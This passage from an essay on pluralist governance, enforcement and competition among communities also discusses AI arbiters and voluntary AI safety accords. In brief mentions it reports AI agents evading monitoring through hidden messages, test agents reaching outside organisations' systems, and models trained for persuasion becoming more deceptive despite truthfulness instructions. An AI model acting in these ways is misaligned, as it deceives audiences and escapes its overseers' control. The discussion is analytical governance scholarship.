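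The historical evidence somewhat favours Cowen and Sutter. Medieval merchant guilds organised boycotts of rulers who mistreated their members, and Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that this made trade safer. Sheilagh Ogilvie has argued that the same guilds used their power to exclude competitors and raise prices. But many guilds had privileges from rulers, so they don't show that a cartel could last on its own.

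### Promises that others can check

AI might make distributed enforcement work better, because AI agents may be able to make promises that others can verify, which people can rarely do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, since each program cooperates only if it sees that the other will too. In a simpler version, a program holds a payment and releases it on delivery, and neither method needs a boycott.

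Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, propose governing some AI systems in a similar way, by building rules into the protocols the systems run on. These rules would limit what an agent can do, so nobody would have to find and punish its owner. To show how durable such code can be, they cite Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service on a public blockchain that kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to more than five years in prison.

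A promise written into such code would have the same drawback as an irrevocable charter for Próspera, because it would bind people who had no part in making it. Hu and Rong want protocols to meet four conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. Contestability means that people must be able to challenge the rules. A successful challenge has no effect unless somebody can change the code, and whoever can change it could also break the promise.

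Verification between communities also has limits. You can work out what a simple program will do by reading its code, but you can't do the same for a large language model by reading its weights. A community can also show its neighbours one agent and use another. And a program can withhold payment for rotten grain only if someone truthfully reports that the grain was rotten.

AI may also make monitoring cheaper. Milgrom and colleagues concluded that states eventually replaced merchant judges because a state could seize a cheat's property, which saved every trader the cost of checking on every partner. That advantage would shrink if AI agents made the checks almost free. In the merchants' example, free enquiries would raise the value of future trade from 6 to 9. Traders would then stay honest even if cheating earned 10 instead of 7, and at 7 they would no longer give in to the judge's blackmail.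 But the risk of losing fees also deterred the judge from demanding bribes, so a judge who charged nothing would need some other reason to be honest.

The same technology would help cartels. The main weakness of price-fixing is that members secretly offer discounts, and agents that can detect cheating can detect those too. The large numbers Friedman relies on would then offer less protection against collusion.

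Agents may also learn to hide what they do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists among its dangers agents that evade monitoring by coordinating through hidden messages. The report describes three settings for AI agents. In the first, a single organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules. In the third, agents meet on public networks with no central authority, and any governance comes from many centres. The controls are further out of each organisation's reach in each successive setting.

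### An arbiter that only judges

If several communities wanted the shared judgement of Hadfield and Weingast's model but distrusted one another's courts, they could choose an AI model together as arbiter. They could examine how its developers trained it and test it on old disputes until all of them were satisfied. When two communities quarrelled, each would submit its evidence, and the arbiter would only publish a ruling with reasons. The other communities would decide for themselves whether to stop trading with the loser.

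Hadfield and Weingast saw two problems with having people simply consult a judge beforehand. The number of questions would overwhelm a single judge, and people would have to reveal private plans to ask them. An AI arbiter would avoid both problems if every community kept its own copy of the model, because each could ask as often as it liked without revealing its plans.

Private copies would help wrongdoers as well. A community could keep rewording its description of a planned land grab until its copy of the arbiter excused it, and could test how to word its evidence in the same way. Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and prone to fabricating answers. Human judges have weaknesses too, but nobody can rehearse a case in front of an exact copy of the judge. The arbiter also depends on others for facts. If a community denies that it is holding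 people against their will, somebody has to go in and check.

The arbiter would still be a central authority, though it couldn't compel anybody. A joint boycott works only if everyone follows the same rulings, and Hadfield and Weingast conclude that someone must have the last word on unclear cases. They suggest this is why an established legal system usually has a single supreme court. If communities reliably acted on the arbiter's rulings, a false one could cut an innocent community off from all its trading partners at once. Whoever controlled the arbiter could threaten communities with such a ruling, as a corrupt judge at the fairs could have done.

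When evenly matched agencies accept a common judge, Nozick counts them as one system, which is already close to a state. Bostrom's moral code, whose followers penalise those who reject it, also counts as a singleton if it coordinates the whole world. By these standards, an arbiter whom everyone obeyed on every matter would be a world government, even if it had no police.

The arbiter differs from a government with an army because the communities could stop obeying it. Every boycott hurts the communities that carry it out, so they might refuse to join one over a ruling they thought absurd. But in some versions of the merchants' system, traders also punish anyone who fails to join a boycott, so the arbiter could declare a community that refused alone to be a wrongdoer too. The communities would need a way to object together, perhaps a vote that suspends a ruling until a panel of people has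 reviewed it.

They could also limit the arbiter's subject matter, for example to trade and borders, and leave schooling and religion alone. But a ban on a neighbour's AI tutors concerns both trade and schooling, and an arbiter that ruled on such cases would set the limits of its own power.

A boycott also has little effect on a community that can take what it wants from its neighbours by force. The arbiter could rule against an invader, but the other communities would have to risk their lives to enforce the ruling, and their willingness to give up trade in a boycott is weak evidence that they would.

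Finally, models go out of date, and the communities would have to choose a successor while some of them were unhappy with recent rulings. If half of them adopted one model and half another, the two groups would boycott over different wrongs. In the example of the seller and the two buyers, each buyer would again be boycotting alone, and the seller could ignore each boycott.

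## Harms that cross borders

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the seller cheats one buyer at a time, and the victim knows who did it. But smoke, or a virus that escapes from a laboratory, can hurt people in communities that never dealt with whoever caused the harm. Such spillovers are the main exception to the economic argument for letting communities decide things for themselves.

### When local choice is best

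In his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, Wallace Oates compared a central government that gives every community the same amount of a service with local governments that each provide what their own residents want. If local provision costs no more, it does at least as well as central provision, and better where tastes differ between communities. Economists call this the decentralisation theorem. It assumes that the service affects only the community that provides it. *Optimal fiscal federalism* presents Oates's approach as a balance between two kinds of waste, one from uniform central provision and the other from local governments ignoring their effects on other communities.

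Suppose two towns treat their sewage, and x units of treatment cost a town x²/2. The first town values each unit at 2 and the second at 6, so acting separately they buy 2 units and 6 units. Now suppose they share a river, and each unit one town buys also gives the other half the benefit of a unit of its own. Neither town buys more than before, because it would pay the whole cost of the extra treatment and get only part of the benefit.

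| Benefit that reaches the other town | Total gain if each town decides | Total gain under the best uniform rule | Total gain with the best amount for each town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Half | 32 | 36 | 37 |

The uniform rule does better than local choice once about 31% of the benefit crosses the border. But when half the benefit crosses, the rule makes both towns buy 6 units, and the first town's gain falls from 8 to zero. A central government could improve on this by setting a different amount for each town, but it would need to know how much each town values clean water, and both towns have reasons to mislead it.

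Larger spillovers don't always strengthen the case for a central government. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that if local governments spend more than a central one would, a rise in spillovers can benefit residents more under local than central control.

### What bargaining can repair

Suppose ten communities each gain 5 from an activity that harms each of the other nine by 1. Whatever the others do, a community is 5 better off if it continues the activity, so all ten continue. Each then gains 5, loses 9 and ends at −4, although all would be at zero if none of them did it.

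If the communities could sign an enforceable contract, they would all agree to stop. Bargaining can also improve on a ban. If one community gained 12 from the activity instead of 5, it could continue, pay each of the others slightly more than the 1 that each loses, and still be better off.

Without a court, each community would prefer to stay out while the others stop.

| Communities that stop | Result for each that stops | Result for each that carries on | Total |
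|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −4 | −40 |
| 6 | −4 | 2 | −16 |
| 7 | −3 | 3 | −12 |
| 9 | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 |

A pact of seven can hold. If one member left, the other six would be no better off than with no pact, so they would have no reason to continue, and the leaver would drop from −3 to −4. A pact of eight can't hold, because if one member left, the other seven would continue and the leaver would rise from −2 to 3. The voluntary pact therefore removes 28 of the 40 units of damage, and the three communities that refused to join do best.

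With a hundred communities, the largest pact that holds still has seven members, because the restraint of the six others is enough to make up for the 5 that each member gives up. But seven communities now do only 7% of the damage. In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett similarly found that environmental treaties that nobody enforces can keep many members only when cooperation offers little benefit.

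The ten communities could instead insist that the pact takes effect only if all of them sign. If the last community refused, the other nine would together lose 36, so it could demand almost that much for its signature. Every community would therefore want to sign last, and the talks might never finish.

One of the ten could also break the agreement by secretly resuming, and the others would then lose 1 each. They could threaten to resume too, but carrying out the threat would take each of them from −1 to −4, so they would rather tolerate the breach. They need a penalty that takes little from them and more than 5 from the cheat, or more still if some breaches go unnoticed.

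Trade restrictions can sometimes penalize countries that stay out of an agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. This was an easier case than most because substitutes were fairly cheap and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change.

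### One disaster that reaches everyone

A pact that removes most of a harm is much less useful when a single failure can hurt everybody. Suppose 1,000 communities each run an independent 0.1% yearly risk of causing a disaster that reaches everyone, such as the escape of an engineered virus. Each could call itself careful, since it would expect to cause such a disaster about once in a thousand years. But the chance that all of them avoid it in a given year is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

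If 700 of the communities eliminated their risk and 300 did nothing, the yearly chance would still be 26%, and the chance over a decade would be 95%. To reduce the yearly chance to 1%, either every community would have to cut its risk a hundredfold or 990 of them would have to eliminate theirs. A single central project ten times as dangerous as any one community's would also carry a 1% yearly risk.

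The calculation assumes that the accidents are independent. If all the communities used the same equipment with the same hidden flaw, their accidents would tend to happen together, and the yearly chance of at least one would be lower. That chance also depends heavily on the worst members. Ten reckless communities, each with a 5% yearly risk, produce a 40% yearly chance of an accident by themselves.

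Damages, fines and boycotts all come after the harm, so they can't help much if the harm destroys the people who would impose them. Somebody has to inspect laboratories beforehand, including those in communities that don't want inspectors. Even Krier, who hopes that AI agents will settle most conflicts by bargaining, makes an exception for catastrophic risks.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are useful technologies, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We were lucky with nuclear weapons, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery,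 some glass and a piece of metal would have been enough to make one. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

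- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out an illegal act.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He thinks changing people's motives wouldn't help much. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the danger from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

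He concludes that a general solution needs policing good enough to stop almost any forbidden act before it happens, and global governance strong enough to make every state do its part. For the policing, he describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officials investigate anything suspicious. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A state that refused to monitor its people because it valued their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates.

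This is a serious conflict for a pluralist order, because some communities would form to escape that kind of monitoring. Bostrom wants the new powers only for acts that nearly everyone condemns and for coordination failures that could devastate civilisation. Such an enforcer could leave schooling and religion alone, but it would still have to watch everyone, including people at school and at prayer, to find the one person building a weapon.

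Bostrom also thinks waiting for clear evidence of a danger is risky. International talks can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he admits this would make oppression more likely.

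He says little about the dangers of central control and does not judge whether they outweigh the benefits. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and he repeats his warning that a bad world government might never be reformed. If a world enforcer had a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, it would have about a 63% chance of becoming one within a century, the same as the yearly chance of disaster in the example of the 1,000 communities. I don't know of any good way to estimate either risk, so comparing them depends mostly on judgement.

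A system that searches for people planning mass murder would also make mistakes. If one person in a million is such a plotter, there are about 8,000 worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Harsh treatment might also turn some innocent people into the enemies the system was built to find.

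The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom suggests a narrower measure, in which a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. This involves watching a few firms instead of everybody, and separate communities could perhaps agree to it. It works only while the dangerous step requires rare equipment, and a community that let anyone buy a machine would undo it for all the others.

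### Ostrom's reply on climate

Elinor Ostrom (2010) considered a milder version of the problem nine years before Bostrom's article, in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*. She disputed the view that nobody will cut greenhouse gas emissions until a global authority forces them to. She argued that research on smaller shared resources had found a surprising amount of voluntary cooperation, and that cutting emissions often has local benefits, such as lower fuel bills, better health and cleaner city air.

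In the ten-community example, suppose that stopping the activity also gives a community cleaner air worth 6. The community will then stop without a pact. If the cleaner air is worth only 3, the community still gains 2 by carrying on. Ostrom's argument is therefore strongest where local benefits make up for most of what a community loses by stopping, and she thought better information would show people more of those benefits.

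In 2010, Elinor Ostrom listed efforts already under way to limit climate change. More than 1,000 American mayors had pledged to cut their cities' emissions, ten states in the north-eastern United States were auctioning permits to power stations, and the European Union had a carbon market covering about 12,000 industrial plants. At Oberlin College, feedback, education and incentives reduced electricity use in student dormitories by 32%.

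Ostrom also warned that factories might move to places with weaker rules, a problem known as leakage. She also reported that unqualified consultants were certifying projects and some polluters were free riding. Some firms appeared to be making a waste gas mainly to earn credits for destroying it, since the credits could be worth almost twice as much as the refrigerant they were selling. She called an international treaty a necessary part of the solution but argued against doing nothing until one was reached.

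Parallel efforts have since had some success, though much less than the problem requires. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalty for missing it, so it is closer to Ostrom's approach than to an enforceable treaty. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's annual report, emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. They reached 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) reports that renewable energy has boomed and climate policies have cut emissions in many places. These totals don't separate the effect of policy on the slowdown from the effects of cheaper technology and slower economic growth.

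Even if countries keep all their current pledges, emissions in 2035 will be only 11% to 15% lower than in 2025. The best remaining path back to 1.5°C of warming in a UN report requires a 45% cut. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) puts warming by 2100 at 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement, and no one could make it stay or charge it for leaving. The gap between countries' pledges and their policies seems to have narrowed, but mainly because the UN report no longer counts the American pledge. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that American emissions rose far more in 2025 than any other country's.

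Some governments have partly addressed leakage without a world authority. Since January 2026 the European Union has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, so producers gain less by moving abroad. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, the charge relies on access to a market, so it can only influence countries that want to sell to Europe.

Less warming does less damage, so every tonne of emissions that a city avoids helps even if other cities do nothing. Parallel efforts are therefore a sensible response to climate change. In the 1,000-community example, however, a disaster is still almost certain within a decade despite the efforts of 700 communities. Bostrom accepts a similar distinction. Dangerous warming takes time to build up, so governments can hold polluters responsible afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape.

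### Voluntary pledges on AI

Harms from powerful AI systems may spread more like a virus than like smoke, but so far governments and companies have mostly relied on voluntary measures to limit them. In 2026, AI agents being tested at more than one company reached the systems of outside organisations. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* notes that no international standard governed such tests.

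In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators examine its models and safety practices closely. At the end of that month, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Nobody can enforce it in court. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

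Anthropic's promise is the best documented so far. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

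Most of the accord's deadlines are still ahead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

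The companies choose who examines them, which weakens the checks. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, just as a judge at the fairs had a reason to please whoever paid him.

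The accord also doesn't show that AI companies would restrain themselves without a government. The signatories know that Congress could pass a binding law, and states such as California already have. The Raymond Basin pumpers also negotiated under the threat of binding rules. An AI developer in a country that hasn't signed faces no such pressure from Washington, but its accidents could still affect everyone.

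### Goods that everyone values and nobody funds

Benefits can cross borders too. People in many communities may want to end poverty in distant countries or protect wild animals they will never see. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons.

Imagine 1,000 communities, each with one unit to spend. A unit spent on a community's own projects is worth 1 to that community, while a unit spent on a shared good is worth 0.01 to every community. If they decide separately, each funds its own projects and gets 1. If they all fund the shared good instead, each gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. But a community that keeps its unit while the other 999 contribute gets 1 + 9.99 = 10.99, so each has an incentive not to contribute.

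Forethought's researchers at first hoped that advanced AI would let people solve this with voluntary contracts, but they now doubt it. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs prevents free riding, but a single refusal keeps it from taking effect. If each of the 1,000 communities is 99.9% likely to sign, the contract still fails about 63% of the time. If 90% of signatures are enough, each community will sign only if it thinks its signature might be decisive. The researchers' model suggests that such contracts usually fail among thousands of people or more unless the gains are enormous.

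They also worry that people could change their values to avoid paying. Someone who no longer cares about a good will refuse to help fund it, and the organisers will then leave that person out of the deal. A community might similarly raise its children not to care.

Forethought sees one way to get people to contribute without an enforcer. If a person treats her own choice as evidence of what many similar agents elsewhere will choose, contributing looks much more worthwhile to her. This argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on such agents existing.

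The researchers therefore favour spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a fairly small number, that can tax people to fund what they value in common. They warn against a world of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute. Under some assumptions about what people want, a single dictator would spend more on shared goods than many people who can't coordinate, because the dictator's private wants are easier to satisfy.

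This is an argument for a larger enforcer than the six jobs require, since none of them includes taxing communities to fund good causes. It also depends on people's future preferences. Forethought acknowledges that people today seem to give a fixed share of their money to causes they care about, however much good it would do. If that continues, better coordination won't raise the total. Taxes also fall on people who don't value the good at all. The shared goal might also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, and the common fund could then make an unpopular community pay for a campaign against its own customs.

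## Does competition keep communities different?

Communities may come to resemble one another because a higher authority orders them to, or because they have to compete for residents, investment or trade. A pluralist order that relies on competition to discipline its rulers therefore risks losing the differences it exists to protect.

### Differences between communities and within them

Tiebout sorting makes communities differ more from one another and makes the people within each one more alike. Suppose two towns have equal populations, and half of all their residents want a swimming pool. The table gives the chance that two people picked at random disagree about the pool.

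| Share wanting a pool in each town | Both from the same town | One from each town |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 68% |
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two chances always average 50%, because sorting moves people without changing what they want. A dissenter in a fully sorted town can move to one that suits them but has no allies at home, and the children there have no neighbors who live differently.

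Sorted groups may then drift further apart. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups drawn from their own city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of most groups disagreed less with one another, even in anonymous answers.

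Over the long run, though, American communities have become more alike. In 2003 Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf reasoned that if people chose their homes only for the local services, cheaper travel should have made communities more different. They compared counties from 1850 to 1990 and municipalities from 1870 to 1990, and found that differences in policy, and in proxies for what residents wanted, had shrunk. People may still have sorted themselves by local services, but stronger forces made communities more alike.

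### How competition could erase differences

In a race to the bottom, governments competing for business cut taxes or rules further than any of them would like. In 1986, George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski published the standard model of this for taxes. In their model, many identical towns share a fixed national stock of capital that can move freely, and each town taxes the capital within its borders to pay for public services.

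Suppose a town has 100 machines and taxes each at 10. If it raises the tax to 11, five machines leave, so revenue rises only from 1,000 to 1,045. The machines' owners can earn as much elsewhere, so the increase falls on the town's workers and landowners, who lose about 97.5 in wages and rents. They will accept it only if each extra unit of public spending is worth about 2.2 to them. If every town raised the tax together, the machines would have nowhere to go, and the increase would be worthwhile whenever the extra spending was worth more than it cost. When towns set their taxes separately, they all spend too little, and none ends up with more machines.

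The towns in the model are identical, but the same arithmetic applies to towns that differ. If one town values the extra spending at 1.3 per unit and its neighbour values it at 2, neither raises the tax, so an outsider can't tell them apart by their budgets. A town that values it at 3 still raises the tax. Competition therefore preserves only the differences that communities care about enough to accept the losses it imposes. Michael Keen and Maurice Marchand showed in 1997 that competition can also distort what governments buy, with too much spent on things that attract business, such as airports, and too little on things that only residents enjoy, such as libraries.

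Scott Alexander extended the argument beyond taxes in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay published within two months of his Archipelago proposal. He uses Moloch, a biblical god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for any competition in which people can get ahead by giving up something they value. Once one competitor does so, the others must follow or lose. They end up level again, but without what they gave up. In one of his examples, rats on a fertile island have time for art until the population outgrows the food. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging then loses fewer members each generation, and eventually no rat makes any art.

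Alexander thinks four things have slowed this process so far. Resources are sometimes plentiful, bodies have physical limits, businesses and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters, and people can coordinate, usually through rules that somebody enforces. He expects technology to weaken the first three. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than a person, for example, a plantation no longer has to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept.

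Batu El and James Zou tested a version of this in 2025, in a paper whose title takes its Moloch from Alexander, according to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*. They trained small language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, so human audiences might have punished the lies more. The experiment also shows competitors becoming less honest, which is not quite the same as becoming more alike.

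### How competition could sustain them

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes Alexander's conclusion in a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He calls a future with one dominant system "AI monotheism" and one with many competing systems "AI polytheism". People who fear AI polytheism usually expect competition to strip the systems of their original values. But many kinds of plankton still exist after billions of years of intense competition in an ocean that is much the same everywhere.

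Millidge gives several reasons why competition can keep species different. Returns to any one ability diminish, and no organism has enough energy to be good at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others. Above all, when a strategy becomes common, others gain more by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. In one Californian lizard species, it stops any of three types of male from taking over for long. Orange-throated males seize territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones out.

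Millidge also argues that competition produced human kindness and fairness in the first place, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and groups last only if they punish cheats. He therefore disagrees with Alexander about the effects of spare resources. Alexander thinks they allow people to make art, while Millidge thinks they mostly produce random drift towards things "which are not even really what we value". A pluralist could reply that a pluralist order should allow communities with strange tastes. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects instead to the assumption that people are wholly selfish, and argues that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish.

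Competing governments specialise much as competing species do. Nevada attracted visitors with gambling and quick divorces when other states restricted both. South Dakota abolished its limits on interest rates in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit-card business there.

But one community's specialization can make another's rules ineffective. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in any state the interest rate its home state allowed. Once banks could lend from South Dakota, which allowed high rates, other states' limits on credit-card interest meant little, whatever their voters wanted.

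### Which differences survive

Whether Millidge's argument helps a community depends on what makes that community different. Suppose ten towns each choose between farming and tourism. Farming earns a town 12 minus the number of towns that farm, and tourism earns it 8 minus the number that choose tourism. If seven towns farm and three choose tourism, each earns 5. Any town that switched would earn 4, so the mixture lasts.

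Now suppose some of the towns keep a strict Sabbath, which costs them 1 whichever trade they follow. If people gradually move to the towns that earn more, or those towns' customs spread, the Sabbath will disappear, but there will still be seven farming towns and three tourist towns. Farming and tourism both last because each pays better when it is rarer, while the Sabbath costs a town the same however many towns keep it.

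Frequency dependence also protects roles rather than the particular communities that fill them. There will always be about three tourist towns, but not necessarily the same three. Similarly, life remains diverse even though most species that have ever lived are extinct.

Millidge expects competition to preserve mostly shared values. He thinks a society of AIs might invent something like liberalism, much as unrelated animals evolve similar features. If he is right, competitors might all become fairly decent, which is a good reason to fear competition less, but they would be decent in similar ways. Even this depends on conditions that may not hold. The agents need roughly equal power and long memories, and they must find it too hard to calculate in every case whether cheating would benefit them. An agent that could do the calculation would have no use for a general rule against stealing. Millidge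 also concedes that the competition may end in a singleton.

However, some demanding customs strengthen the communities that keep them. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strict churches are strong because their demands put off half-hearted members, so those who remain contribute more. The Amish restrict cars, electricity and schooling, yet they have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000, because they have large families and most of their children stay. Alexander's account implies that these restrictions should have made them lose out long ago.

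The state has helped the Amish, though. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, the Supreme Court allowed them in 1972 to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, and a national army defends them although they refuse to fight. So they are good evidence that a community can give up a great deal of efficiency and still grow, but only under a state that protects it.

### Company charters and state taxes

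The best-known competition between American states is over company law, where a company can choose the law of any state without moving its offices or staff. New Jersey led until 1913, when it tightened its rules under Governor Woodrow Wilson and companies began to choose Delaware instead. About two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are now incorporated in Delaware, and fees and taxes from companies incorporated there supply more than a fifth of the state's general revenue.

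In 1974 the law professor William Cary called competition between states for incorporations a race for the bottom. He argued that because managers choose where to incorporate, states write laws that favour managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so managers have a reason to choose good law. The evidence is mixed. Robert Daines estimated in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage was limited to small companies and had disappeared by the late 1990s.

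Competition among the fifty states for incorporations has left Delaware far ahead, whether or not its corporate law is good. In Tiebout's model, a beach town stops growing when its beach is full, which leaves room for other towns. Delaware's law has no such limit, and it becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, because judges decide more cases and lawyers everywhere learn the rules. Online communities, or communities that license a legal code from elsewhere, could concentrate in the same way. There may be less variety when leaving is very easy and crowding isn't a problem than when moving is a nuisance.

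Delaware still faces competition from other states. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package in 2024, Tesla moved its legal home to Texas. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that benefit those who control a company.

No single state has won the competition over taxes. According to *The Forever War*, Mississippi began in 1936 to lure northern factories with low taxes, cheap land and low wages, and other Southern states soon followed. Much of the later competition has moved jobs around without creating many. According to a statement quoted by the Tax Justice Network (2014), which campaigns against such competition, subsidies for firms crossing the border between Kansas and Missouri had cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of dollars for "little or no new economic activity". Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh found in 2019 that when a state's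 taxes reduced the business that multistate firms did there, about half of the reduction came from firms moving business to other states.

But states don't just copy each other's tax cuts. Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson concluded in 2017 that when competing states lowered taxes on capital, a state was more likely to raise its own. Wildasin (2023) considers the popular idea that low taxes attract people and businesses partly true but seriously incomplete. American states also still differ a lot on questions their voters care about. Washington State's minimum wage is more than twice that of Texas, even though employers could move.

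### Do governments try enough different things?

Supporters of federalism also hope that its members will discover better policies by trying different ones. The Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. Callander and Harstad (2015) use a mathematical model in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* to ask whether states would run the right experiments.

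Suppose an experiment costs a district 0.3, has an even chance of success, and is worth 1 if it succeeds. A district on its own would try it, since the expected benefit is 0.5. Now suppose a neighbour with the same tastes is also experimenting, and successes are free to copy. The district then benefits from its own attempt only if that attempt succeeds and the neighbour's fails. That happens a quarter of the time, so the attempt is worth 0.25 to the district, and it waits for its neighbour instead. But the neighbour could also have copied a success, so the attempt was worth 0.5 to the two together, more than the 0.3 it would have cost.

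If the neighbour's policy suits the district so badly that copying it would mean a loss of 0.2 or more, the district goes back to running its own experiment. Each district therefore gains by making its policy unattractive to copy. The 2013 working paper shows that districts will do this even when it means choosing a policy they like less, and that districts with similar tastes exaggerate their differences most. A moderate difference in tastes, such as Tiebout sorting might produce, reduces the problem. In slides from 2012, Callander and Harstad suggest that California experiments with liberal policies because nobody else will.

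This argument supports the idea that competition sustains difference, but some of the difference is tactical. We learn little about what residents value from tactical differences, which also make each experiment less useful to everyone else. The proposed remedy is for a central government to let districts experiment and later impose one district's policy on all of them. Each district then tries to develop the policy that the centre will choose, so their experiments become more alike. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) gives the example of Massachusetts's health insurance reform under Governor Mitt Romney, whose main elements later became national policy. This approach may work well there, but imposing one policy on communities that disagree about religion would end the pluralist order.

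The model is not based on data, and it assumes that nobody can move. Other research also finds too little experimentation, but not that a central government always does better. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation*, found that a central government experiments more than local ones only if the same policies tend to work everywhere. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, add that states avoid experiments both because they fear failure and because they can wait for others to try first. Volden (2006) showed that American states mostly learn from states like themselves, so a good idea may never reach the communities that are most different.

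### When everyone asks the same adviser

Communities could also become more alike by taking advice from the same few AI models. Laukkonen and colleagues list a lack of diverse viewpoints among existing alignment failures, and researchers have begun to measure it.

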